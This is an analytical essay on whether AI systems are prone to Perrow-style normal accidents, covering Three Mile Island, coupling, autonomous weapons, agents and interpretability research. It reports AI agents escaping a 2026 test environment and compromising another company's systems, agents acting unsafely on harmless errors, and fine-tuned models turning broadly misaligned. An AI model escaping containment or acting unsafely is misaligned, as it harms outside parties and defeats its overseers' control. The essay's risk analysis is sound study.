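# Is advanced AI a normal accident technology?

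## What a normal accident is

A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which several failures interact in a way that the system's designers did not foresee and its operators could not understand in time. The American sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and developed a general theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999). He argued that certain technologies will sooner or later have them, however well people run them, because of the way their parts connect. He had reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and ships in mind.

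### Three Mile Island

The plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had two separate water circuits. In the first, high-pressure water carried heat away from the radioactive core. In the second, that heat turned water into steam, which drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with water in its lower half and steam above, cushioned pressure changes in the first circuit.

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, with Unit 2 running at 97 percent power, the pumps feeding the second circuit stopped. The probable cause was a little water that had leaked into the air lines controlling some valves, which had happened at least twice before. The turbine shut down automatically. With nothing drawing off the heat, pressure in the first circuit rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to release some of it. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into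 the core and ended the chain reaction. The plant had responded as designed, but the core still gave off about 6 percent of its earlier heat, which had to be removed.

Emergency pumps started, to replace the lost flow, but no water arrived because a valve on each emergency line was closed, probably since a test two days before. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They found the closed valves after eight minutes. The delay itself did little damage, but it took up attention the operators needed elsewhere.

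At Three Mile Island, a relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds but stuck open. Its light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open, but when the light went out, the operators concluded that the valve had shut. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped, more than a third of the total.

The operators faced confusing readings. Pressure in the reactor was falling while the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and no instrument measured the water in the core itself. Two minutes into the accident, high-pressure pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because a full tank can no longer cushion the pipes against shocks, so they turned one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Soon afterwards,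 water in the reactor began flashing into steam, which pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The core was running short of water, but the operators took the rising pressurizer level as proof that it had plenty.

Another clue was the hot drain pipe below the relief valve, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the pipe was usually hot. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the trivial ones. After an hour the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with water. The operators again followed their training and shut the pumps down, which stopped the forced flow through the core. Someone closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m. and ended the leak. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and over half of the core eventually melted. The containment building held. *Nuclear Reactor Partial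 Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) records no deaths or injuries and a cost of US$973 million.

The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, blamed the operators. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the event would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it traced their mistakes to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It also found that a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had warned in writing 13 months earlier that operators at another plant had made the same error, but no new instructions followed. The Commission concluded that, with so many deficiencies, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

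A better company and a better regulator could have repaired the deficiencies the Commission found, but Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that this would not have been enough. The operators had to decide whether to cut back the pumps before they could know what sort of accident they were in. Some of the manufacturer's own experts shared the operators' fear of a full pressurizer, which is why the warning had stalled. Utilities were also sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the one that mattered could be identified only in hindsight. Perrow's best evidence is that the new instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous when another plant followed them a few months later. The industry then moved back towards the old instructions, so the correct rule was evidently not obvious.

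### Complexity and coupling

In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators would have handled any one of them easily, but they could not handle all four together. Most of the theory is an attempt to describe the systems in which such combinations can arise.

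Perrow's theory of normal accidents starts by distinguishing linear from complex interactions. Linear interactions follow the expected sequence of production or are easy to see even if unplanned. In Perrow's example, a crane operator sees the hoist fail above a boiler. Nobody planned for the load to hit the boiler, but the operator can see what will happen. Complex interactions fall outside the expected sequence, and operators either cannot see them or cannot immediately understand them. Either nobody intended these interactions, or somebody did and the operators have forgotten.

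A tanker accident on the Mississippi illustrates this better than a reactor does. The *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a submerged wreck, which happened to gash the hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil. No designer had connected the oil tank to the engine room, but the two were close together.

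Interactive complexity is the degree to which the parts of a system can affect each other in these unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Perrow lists the features that produce it, each with its linear counterpart:

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Equipment packed close together | Equipment spread out |
| Common-mode connections, where one component serves several others and can take them all down | Connections that serve one purpose each |
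| Interlinked subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Few substitutes for people or materials | Easy substitution |
| Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Multiple controls that affect each other | Single-purpose, separate controls |
| Indirect information, from which operators must infer the state of the system | Direct readings |
| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |

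Operators at Three Mile Island relied heavily on indirect information. An indicator light showed the command sent to a valve rather than the valve's actual position, and they had to guess the reactor's water level from the level in a different tank. Understanding of the plant's processes was also limited. During the recovery, an adviser to the Governor of Pennsylvania was assured that the fuel's zirconium casing would not react with steam, but it did.

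Tight coupling means that a system has no slack, so what happens in one part affects another before anyone can intervene. In 1981 Perrow used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" almost as synonyms. In his later book, he separated the two ideas and gave coupling its own list of characteristics.

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| Steps come in a fixed order | The order can change |
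| One way to reach the goal | Several ways |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack available |
| Only the buffers and backups that designers put there | Others turn up by luck or improvisation |
| Only the substitutes that designers provided | Others turn up by luck or improvisation |

How tightly a system is coupled depends partly on engineers' choices. Perrow noted that the steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox's reactor design could boil dry in two or three minutes, while other firms' designs gave operators 15 or 30 minutes. The Babcock & Wilcox design had a commercial advantage because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped. Complexity often comes from similar choices. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another saves fuel, but the connection also means that problems can spread between the stages.

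Perrow distinguishes two types of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a foreseeable sequence. A system accident involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Both begin with a small failure in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Component failure accidents are far more common. *Book Review*, a summary of the 1984 book for university students, gives Perrow's estimates for American nuclear plants. About a tenth of roughly 3,000 event reports a year described accidents, meaning damage or disruption beyond a single part or unit. Perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, were system accidents, nearly all of them harmless to the public.

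Perrow then placed some two dozen activities on a chart, with interactions along one side and coupling along the other. One example from each quarter:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

A dam failure may destroy everything downstream, but its cause will be clear. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but a department can replace an absent teacher, and a dean can reverse a bad decision next term. In a post office, failures rarely interact unexpectedly or spread quickly. Only systems like nuclear plants have failures that both combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone has worked out what they are.

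The differences are of degree. The *Book Review* suggests that 90 percent of interactions are linear in a complex system, compared with 99 percent in a simple one. A system's position on the chart can also change. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible, and jet engines are more linear than the piston engines they replaced. Perrow placed systems on the chart by judgment, and critics such as Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, complain that his concepts are too poorly defined to determine where each system belongs.

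### Safety devices that cause accidents

Engineers usually protect against a part failing by adding a second one, an alarm, or a valve that shuts automatically. Perrow objects that each addition is also a new part that can fail, affect the parts around it, and be misread by operators. The plant at Three Mile Island, for example, had installed the misleading light after an earlier failure of the relief valve, to give operators information they previously couldn't easily get.

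The Fermi reactor near Monroe, Michigan, is a starker example. An advisory safety committee had insisted on adding some pieces of zirconium sheet as a precaution. The coolant tore one piece loose, it blocked the flow, and part of the core melted. The piece was not on the blueprints, so investigators took some time to identify it. Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, so a safety device can do harm even without an unusual interaction.

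Backups protect against failure only so long as they fail independently. A common-mode failure, in which several parts fail at once because they share a cause or a component, removes that protection. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that designers often added complexity to reduce common-mode failures and created new ones as a result. Backups can also make people bolder. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Managers approved its launch in cold weather partly because each joint had a second rubber seal, but the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

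Perrow granted that backups and good equipment help to prevent accidents, but claimed that they are not enough in complex systems. Leveson and colleagues, who are mostly engineers, accept what he says about redundancy but reject his larger conclusion. They argue that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe. Designers can often remove the hazard itself, which may also make the system simpler. This seems right, and it considerably narrows Perrow's argument, which then applies most strongly to systems whose owners can only add safeguards because they cannot or will not change the underlying design.

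### Who should be in charge

The same two properties place conflicting demands on an organization. When interactions are complex, the people closest to the equipment need the freedom to act, because they are most likely to notice something odd. Tight coupling calls for central control and drilled, uniform responses, because there is no time for consultation, a local improvisation may upset another part of the plant, and only those at the top of the organization can see the whole.

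A dam can be run with central control and a university with local discretion. A nuclear plant needs both at once, and Perrow thought it difficult and perhaps impossible for an organization to provide them. The operators at Three Mile Island responded as they had been drilled to, and the response was wrong. But if every crew felt free to overrule its procedures, some would do so when the procedures were right. Perrow found that risky systems mostly erred on the side of centralization, which he attributed to the preferences of managers and designers. He saw no clear solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign.

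### What Perrow did not claim

"Normal" describes a property of the system, not how often accidents happen. Perrow wrote, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." His descriptions of their frequency varied. In 1981 he called normal accidents "infrequent, but far from rare" and expected about sixteen more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the United States within five years, while the book calls normal accidents uncommon, even rare. Because the theory allows these accidents to be rare, a long period without one is weak evidence against it, and the theory is hard to test by counting accidents.

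Perrow did not think a system accident had to be a catastrophe. He treated catastrophic potential, the worst harm a system could do, including to people who neither run nor use it, as separate from complexity and coupling. He recommended abandoning some technologies because they combined all three. Even then, a disaster takes a good deal of bad luck. After the 1984 release of toxic gas at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that could have done the same. None of them had Bhopal's combination of wind, warning time and nearby population.

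Perrow did not count Bhopal, the loss of *Challenger*, the explosion at Chernobyl or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as normal accidents. In each, he wrote, designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. In the purest kind of system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong, and no one is under pressure to produce more or faster. Such pressure causes more small failures and so gives them more chances to combine, but an accident that better management would have prevented is not a normal accident.

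This is a demanding standard, and Three Mile Island may not meet it. The Commission found bad management everywhere it looked, and Perrow thought the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents. But he argued that an accident would have happened eventually even if it had. The distinction between Three Mile Island and Bhopal therefore depends on a judgment about what would have happened under better management, which an investigation of a single accident can rarely establish. Anyone applying the theory to a new technology faces the same difficulty, because even a long list of disasters caused by haste or neglect does not show that the technology is prone to normal accidents.

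### The reply from high-reliability research

Some organizations seem to run hazardous systems for decades with very few serious accidents, and from the late 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied how. They looked at operations such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, and attributed their safety to habits: constant attention to small failures, distrust of simple explanations, a high priority on safety, and front-line workers who know the technology well enough to depart from a foolish rule in a crisis. If that is correct, Perrow underrated what an organization can learn to do. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found more support for Perrow's, although Leveson and colleagues note that the same near misses could also show how well defended the system was. Their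 more damaging criticism is of the choice of cases. Air traffic control is safe because engineers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and ample distance between aircraft, and the researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a crew could delay or divert a plane. These organizations are good evidence that people can run a dangerous operation safely when it leaves them room to recover, but much weaker evidence about systems that leave no such room.

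## Conceptual arguments that AI systems fit the theory

Much of the early work that applied Perrow's theory to AI concerned autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets on their own. Debate about these weapons had focused mostly on law and ethics. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research objected that this left out accidents, because the weapons could also fail in ways nobody had anticipated (*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, 2016). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used Perrow's theory to explain how such failures could happen. Stephanie Carvin applied the theory to the same weapons in *Normal Autonomous Accidents* (2017), and others soon extended it to AI in general.

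### Autonomous weapons

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) considered what could happen when an autonomous weapon that usually works fails. The damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long a fault lasts before a person can correct it. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each attack, so its operator can stop after the first mistake. A supervised weapon keeps firing unless someone intervenes. A fully autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

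In Perrow's terms, an operator who approves each attack adds slack to the system. Scharre's example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its software tracks the rounds and blocks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, but a person still confirms each target. Operators who approve the system's targets without question add no slack, and Scharre gives this as one reason Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

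Scharre's best argument is that thousands of weapons running the same program could all make the same mistake, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. That would be a common-mode failure, and it could happen even if each weapon were quite simple.

Scharre's claim that accidents are inevitable is weaker, because it combines two different arguments. The first, which comes from Perrow, is that a complex system has too many possible interactions for anyone to test them all. The second is that rare errors become likely over enough trials. If a weapon mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy once in a million encounters, three million encounters give a 95 percent chance of at least one such mistake. This is correct, but it is equally true of simple machines. Williams and Yampolskiy even write in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) that any system will produce normal accidents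 at a large enough scale, which would leave the term with little meaning. Scharre also lists the loss of *Challenger* among his precedents because the organizations involved were not "sloppy or lazy", although Perrow had excluded it because of its managers' mistakes.

In war, opponents hide their algorithms from each other, may feed each other false data, and gain by acting faster. Scharre compares this with the stock market on May 6, 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall of nearly 10 percent in the Dow Jones Industrial Average within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly. In a 2016 talk in Geneva, Scharre called the military equivalent a "flash war", in which opposing machines escalate a conflict before people can stop them. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) repeats the warning and points out that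 battlefields have no circuit breakers.

A flash war requires both sides to let machines make decisions that escalate the fighting, with nobody able to pause between exchanges. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* objects that such arguments make strong negative assumptions about how armed forces will respond to uncertainty. Commanders who understand the risk may delegate fewer decisions to machines. Scharre's own analysis partly supports this objection, since he found the military value of fully autonomous weapons unclear and thought that people could often approve targets with little delay. But at least 30 countries already have defensive systems that can fire without waiting for approval, because a large missile attack could overwhelm human operators. Even cautious commanders may therefore have little time to intervene when the attacker sets the pace.

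### Opacity, speed and pressure

In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (2018), Matthijs Maas, then a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, extended the argument beyond weapons. He suggested that many AI applications might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, because AI systems are opaque, because they are fast and tightly coupled, because the people who run them have aims other than safety, and because competition makes all of this worse.

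On opacity, Maas points out that nobody can formally prove how a neural network will behave or simulate every situation it may encounter. His most original point is that operators may not recognize a near miss. The habits that high-reliability researchers admired begin with noticing small failures, so an organization that cannot recognize them has little to learn from until a serious one occurs.

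But a system can be opaque without being interactively complex. Opacity matches two entries in Perrow's list, limited understanding and indirect information, but the central idea of interactive complexity is that parts affect one another in unplanned ways. A program that sorts photographs may be impossible to explain and still be connected to almost nothing that it could disrupt. Maas also writes that AI systems suffer from common-mode failures because it can be unclear where an error began. That makes an error hard to diagnose, but a common-mode failure requires a shared fault, like the one in Scharre's fleet of identical weapons.

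Maas called many AI applications tightly coupled, and named internet-connected devices, high-frequency trading, cyber operations and the battlefield. The claim was reasonable for automatic systems in these settings, where a supervisor may be too slow to stop an error, and monitoring software adds parts that can fail unnoticed or encourage people to take more risks. But he gave little reason to extend it to the rest of the AI in use in 2018. How tightly a system is coupled depends on what happens after the computer has finished. A program may score a loan application in a millisecond, but if an employee reads the score the next morning, the bank has hours to catch a mistake. People can also switch most software off safely, whereas the core at Three Mile Island kept producing heat after the reaction stopped.

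His other two reasons concern people. Developers facing a deadline may not report an odd result, companies may hide incidents to protect their designs, and rivals may release systems before testing them properly. All of this is plausible, but Perrow thought such pressure only added to a danger already present in the system. Maas, too, says pressure aggravates the technical problem.

He allows two exceptions, neither of which holds in war. Courts that use an algorithm to advise on prison sentences act slowly enough that someone could find an error or a statistical bias before it does its full damage. In health care, transport and infrastructure, everyone involved wants the system to work safely, so even competitors may share what they learn.

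The argument from slow decisions is much stronger than the argument from a shared interest in safety, because only delay loosens coupling. The staff of a nuclear plant also share an interest in safety, and the plant is still tightly coupled. But delay helps only when someone uses it. Maas himself warns that people come to trust automated advice, and that a human supervisor may serve mainly to take the blame.

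His proposed remedies include running systems more slowly, limiting where they may act alone, and using a variety of AI designs instead of one. He thought these were feasible because AI is easier to reconfigure than a nuclear plant. If he was right, the tight coupling in many AI applications is a choice that their owners could reverse, and accidents are inevitable only where they don't.

### The organization around the AI

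In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, drew on the researchers who had responded to Perrow. He argued that in high-risk uses the AI and the people around it must together form a high-reliability organization. The US Navy had already adopted high-reliability practices on ships with the semi-automated Aegis defense system after one of them, the cruiser *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner.

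Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability. He contrasts two uses of face recognition. At 15 public events, police in South Wales used it to catch 234 people with outstanding warrants, but they also had 2,451 false alarms, 91 percent of all alarms. Officers with time to check each alarm could probably manage this, but an officer could not if a body camera raised a false alarm during a confrontation with someone believed to be armed.

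Dietterich summarizes Perrow's theory without mentioning coupling, but his example depends on it. The software and its error rate could be identical in both cases, and only the available time differs. The main criticism of high-reliability research is that its model organizations had room to recover. Dietterich's rule that users should avoid situations without such room therefore addresses this criticism.

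Dietterich also wants AI systems to watch their human colleagues for overconfidence or inattention, with the power to halt operations. Perrow's objection to safety devices applies here, since a halt at the wrong moment can cause an accident. Dietterich's suggestion to combine several different models provides protection only if the models do not make the same mistakes.

### From loose to tight coupling

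Chan's workshop paper *Loss of Control* (2021) linked normal accidents to the poor performance of AI models on data unlike those they were trained on. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) built on Chan and Maas. It placed current AI beside universities on Perrow's chart, as complex but loosely coupled, and future AI beside nuclear plants.

Their evidence of complexity is that GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI in 2020, has 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and that nobody can interpret how it reaches its outputs. The number of parts is weak evidence by itself, because Perrow was concerned with how parts interact. Bianchi and colleagues have a better argument from the history of machine translation. Older programs worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the result of each. One neural network now does the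 whole job, so an error can pass through unseen. Engineers lose information this way, but a system with fewer separate stages also has fewer places where one stage can disrupt another.

On coupling, Bianchi and colleagues wrote that few systems fed the output of one model into another. They expected this to change, and imagined a language model connected to a car's brakes and steering. But they also described existing voice assistants as tightly coupled to credit cards and other services, which is not entirely consistent. Their examples of harm also don't look much like normal accidents. In one, a translation program rendered "Good morning" as "Attack them", and an innocent man got into trouble. One part failed, and the consequence was easy to foresee once someone acted on the translation without checking it.

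Bianchi and colleagues assumed that AI systems were loosely coupled, but this soon changed. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, a commentary on their essay, observed that OpenAI had begun to support plug-ins, which connect its models to other software. Since 2025, companies have increasingly used AI agents, which take actions through software tools over many steps with little human direction. Bianchi and colleagues also assumed that AI systems were specialized and could not take up tasks for which nobody had designed them, which is no longer true. As a safeguard, they proposed a screen on which the user confirms each operation, but many companies adopt agents to avoid such pauses.

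*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) acknowledged that data on real agent failures was scarce, but predicted a conspicuous failure soon. During an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, agents escaped their test environment and compromised another company's systems. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues cite this incident as evidence that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

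Agents do not fit neatly into Perrow's account of coupling. He considered a system more loosely coupled if it had several ways to reach its goal, and an agent that finds one route blocked can often try another. In a nuclear plant this would be an advantage. But *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) reports that agents from every provider tested sometimes behaved unsafely in response to harmless errors in their environment, and that users could not easily tell when this had happened. An agent's workaround may therefore do more harm than the original error.

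How tightly coupled a system is depends largely on what the agent is allowed to do. There is plenty of slack if the agent edits a copy of a program and waits for a colleague to review the changes, but very little if it can alter a company's live database. Agents have made tight coupling common and easy to create, but a product's owner still decides whether the product has it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which uses "normal" to mean "ordinary", is more reassuring. It predicts that large economic and social effects will take decades and that an increasing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. Slow adoption would give institutions time to learn from one accident before the next, but it would not give an operator more time during an accident.

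### Availability and incompleteness

Bianchi and colleagues thought complexity and coupling were not enough to describe AI, so they added two properties, availability and incompleteness. Availability means almost anyone can obtain and run the technology. Few organizations can build a reactor, but many AI models are free to download and some run on ordinary computers. Incompleteness means a model is accurate only up to a certain level and may fail on unfamiliar data. They ask whether people would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 percent of the time.

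Wider availability increases the expected number of accidents, because more copies mean more chances for something to go wrong, often in the hands of people with no safety training. But it does not make any one system more likely to fail in a way its operators cannot understand. Hammers, for example, are widely available and cause many injuries, but they do not cause normal accidents. The exception is when many users depend on the same foundation model, a large trained neural network on which many products are built, because a fault in that model could affect all the products at once. Perrow's theory already covers this as common-mode failure.

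Incompleteness is more closely connected to the theory, which explains how small failures combine. If two parts fail independently, each once in a thousand uses, they will fail together once in a million. If each fails once in five, they will fail together once in 25. Unreliable parts thus make combined failures far more common, but also more familiar. People who expect a model to be wrong a fifth of the time tend to check its work, so a model that is right so often that they have stopped checking may be more dangerous.

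Neither property replaces complexity or coupling. They supply estimates of exposure and failure rates, which Perrow largely left out.

### Where the system ends

These authors disagree less about AI than about what they are classifying.

| Source | What counts as the system |
|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, on complexity | A single model, such as GPT-3 |
| Bianchi and colleagues, on coupling | A product and the services connected to it |
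| Maas | Sensors, algorithms and human operators |
| Scharre | A weapon and its operator, and in a flash war the enemy's weapons as well |
| Dietterich | The AI and the organization that uses it |

Perrow's theory requires complexity and tight coupling to belong to the same system. Bianchi and colleagues find complexity inside the model and coupling in the connections around it, then combine the two. But a nuclear plant is dangerous because the same parts interact in unexpected ways and leave no time to respond. An inscrutable model connected to one simple device, with a clear limit on what it can make the device do, does not combine the two properties in this way.

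An AI model, a product built on it, and a network of such products have different places on Perrow's chart, and an argument about one does not carry over to the others. Suppose a bank uses a group of AI agents to handle customers' requests. The model alone only produces text, but the bank's product could empty a customer's account if one agent misunderstood another and nothing held up the payment. If many banks use the same model, the relevant system may be the banking network, in which one fault could appear at all of them on the same day.

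Recent work mostly favors a wide boundary for the system. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that researchers underestimate the risks when they look only at models, and would include the people and other agents an agent works with. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) proposes the term "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon" for the point at which individually reliable agents become unstable as a group. *EAIR* (2026), a study of groups of agents inside companies, lists normal accidents among the older ideas that anticipated its categories of risk. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), which also examines the Patriot shootdowns, criticizes the scope of analyses that apply Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory to military software, and looks at how armed forces buy and develop the software.

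Drawing a wide boundary around the system is often right, but it also makes the theory easier to confirm. Almost any large network has some unexpected interactions and some tight connections, so the claim that "AI" is complex and tightly coupled would be true but reveal little about AI. The claim is more informative when it specifies which connection leaves no time to respond and what the AI contributes to it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) partly does this with worked scenarios for electricity grids and social welfare, although a scenario can show only that a sequence of events is conceivable.

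### How far the analogy goes

Nearly all these arguments have the same form: AI shares certain features with reactors and spacecraft, which suffered accidents, so AI will suffer such accidents too. The precedents are a weak point because writers choose them for having failed, and often choose ones that Perrow rejected as examples of his theory. He rejected Chernobyl, for instance, but Bianchi and colleagues write that it unfolded much as he had outlined. Barkett and colleagues are more careful about their three cases, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, which they say show how organizations drift towards failure but not how often they do.

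This kind of analogy can rebut overconfident claims, such as the claim that a product must be safe because each of its parts passed a test. It also suggests where to look for risks, such as a step that nobody can interrupt or a model that two supposedly independent safeguards share. It cannot show that a particular accident was unpreventable. It also cannot supply an accident rate, as Scharre more or less concedes when he says that designers often cannot predict one.

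Barkett and colleagues use the analogy to argue that AI companies are prone to the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a risky practice because it has not yet caused a disaster. They call this complementary to Perrow's account, and both can be true, but the remedies are quite different. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff with the authority to delay a release, and outside evaluators independent of the companies. An accident that those measures would have prevented is not a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

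Engineers who follow Leveson's approach to safety set aside whether accidents are inevitable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) accepts Perrow's point that failure is a normal possibility for a system, but warns against confusing better performance with safety. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) analyzes accidents as failures to enforce a safety constraint, for instance because a controller acted at the wrong time. This partly answers Perrow, because engineers can list dangerous states without foreseeing every route to them. At Three Mile Island, anyone who had listed an uncovered core as a hazard could have asked for an instrument to measure the water level in the core, without imagining the stuck valve or the yellow tag.

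## Laboratory studies of whether neural networks are interactively complex

Laboratory studies offer better evidence of complexity inside a single model than the parameter count that Bianchi and colleagues cited. Researchers can record every number inside a model as it runs, change some of them and see how the output changes. This work, called interpretability research, bears on four of the features Perrow listed as making a system complex: shared components, unplanned interactions, indirect information and limited understanding.

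### How a trained network computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information from one token's list to another's. The second part, a multilayer perceptron, transforms each list separately, using simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which all later parts read. After *L* layers the total is

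h_L = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A_L + M_L)

where h₀ is the original list and A and M are what the attention part and the perceptron of each layer added. The model converts the final total into a probability for every possible next token.

Engineers choose this layout, but they do not choose the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each part does. Training starts from random weights. A program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Nobody drew up a blueprint of what the parts inside a language model do, whereas a reactor has blueprints, even if its operators understand them badly.

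### Shared components

The residual stream is a shared component in Perrow's sense, since almost everything in the network depends on it. Many individual neurons are also shared. They respond strongly to seemingly unrelated concepts, and changing one such neuron can affect the model's behavior on all the concepts it responds to.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a pattern of activity that corresponds to some concept, and researchers usually treat it as a direction in the space of possible activity. If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, the network could read each one without interference from the others. But a space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand such directions, so if a network stores more features than that, some of them must overlap.

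Suppose two features have directions v₁ and v₂, each of length 1, with a dot product of 0.3. (The dot product would be 0 at right angles and 1 if the directions were identical.) When the features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activity is

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂

and reading the first feature means taking the dot product of h with v₁:

v₁ · h = x₁ + 0.3·x₂

If the first feature is absent and the second has a strength of 10, the reading is 3 when it should be 0. With only two features, the network could avoid this error by reading along (v₁ − 0.3v₂)/0.91, which returns exactly x₁. When there are more features than dimensions, no set of reading directions can return the exact strength of every feature.

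Networks can tolerate the overlap because most features are absent most of the time, and a neuron can filter out any signal below a threshold. A serious misreading would require several overlapping features to be strong at once, a combination testers would be unlikely to try. This resembles Perrow's account of how small problems combine. Networks also reuse dimensions to store more in the same space, much as his chemical plants reuse waste heat for efficiency.

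The geometry shows that such errors are possible, but not that they cause much harm. Training tends to remove errors that occur often. Barez and colleagues add that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, since neurons can come to serve several purposes even when there are enough neurons for each purpose to have its own. They also think that network designs permit superposition, and engineers could change those designs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a small network whose neurons researchers can interpret individually, but a network of that size cannot represent abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

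### Unplanned interactions

The best-known example of an unplanned interaction comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, using 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The retrained model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. A version trained on secure code did not do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

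How often it happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20 percent on eight questions the original researchers had selected afterwards for interesting behavior, but 6 percent on the 48 they had fixed in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI paper, reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on wrong advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers also produced it with reinforcement learning, which scored the model's own answers instead of showing it examples of bad ones. When they compared the model's activity before and after training, one of about 2.1 million features stood out, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing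 it made the retrained models behave better. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

Later studies confirmed the effect but found that it varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of the 12 models with downloadable weights they tested, only two showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. They found no clear relationship with model size, and the model with the largest shift had only 14 billion parameters. That model also became less capable, which may account for part of its score. They also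 trained each model only once on each dataset.

Their most useful finding for judging complexity is that a developer who relied on the standard test would have missed a change in the models' behavior. After training on insecure code, the models scored zero on average on the test's eight original questions, yet their answers had become noticeably more discriminatory.

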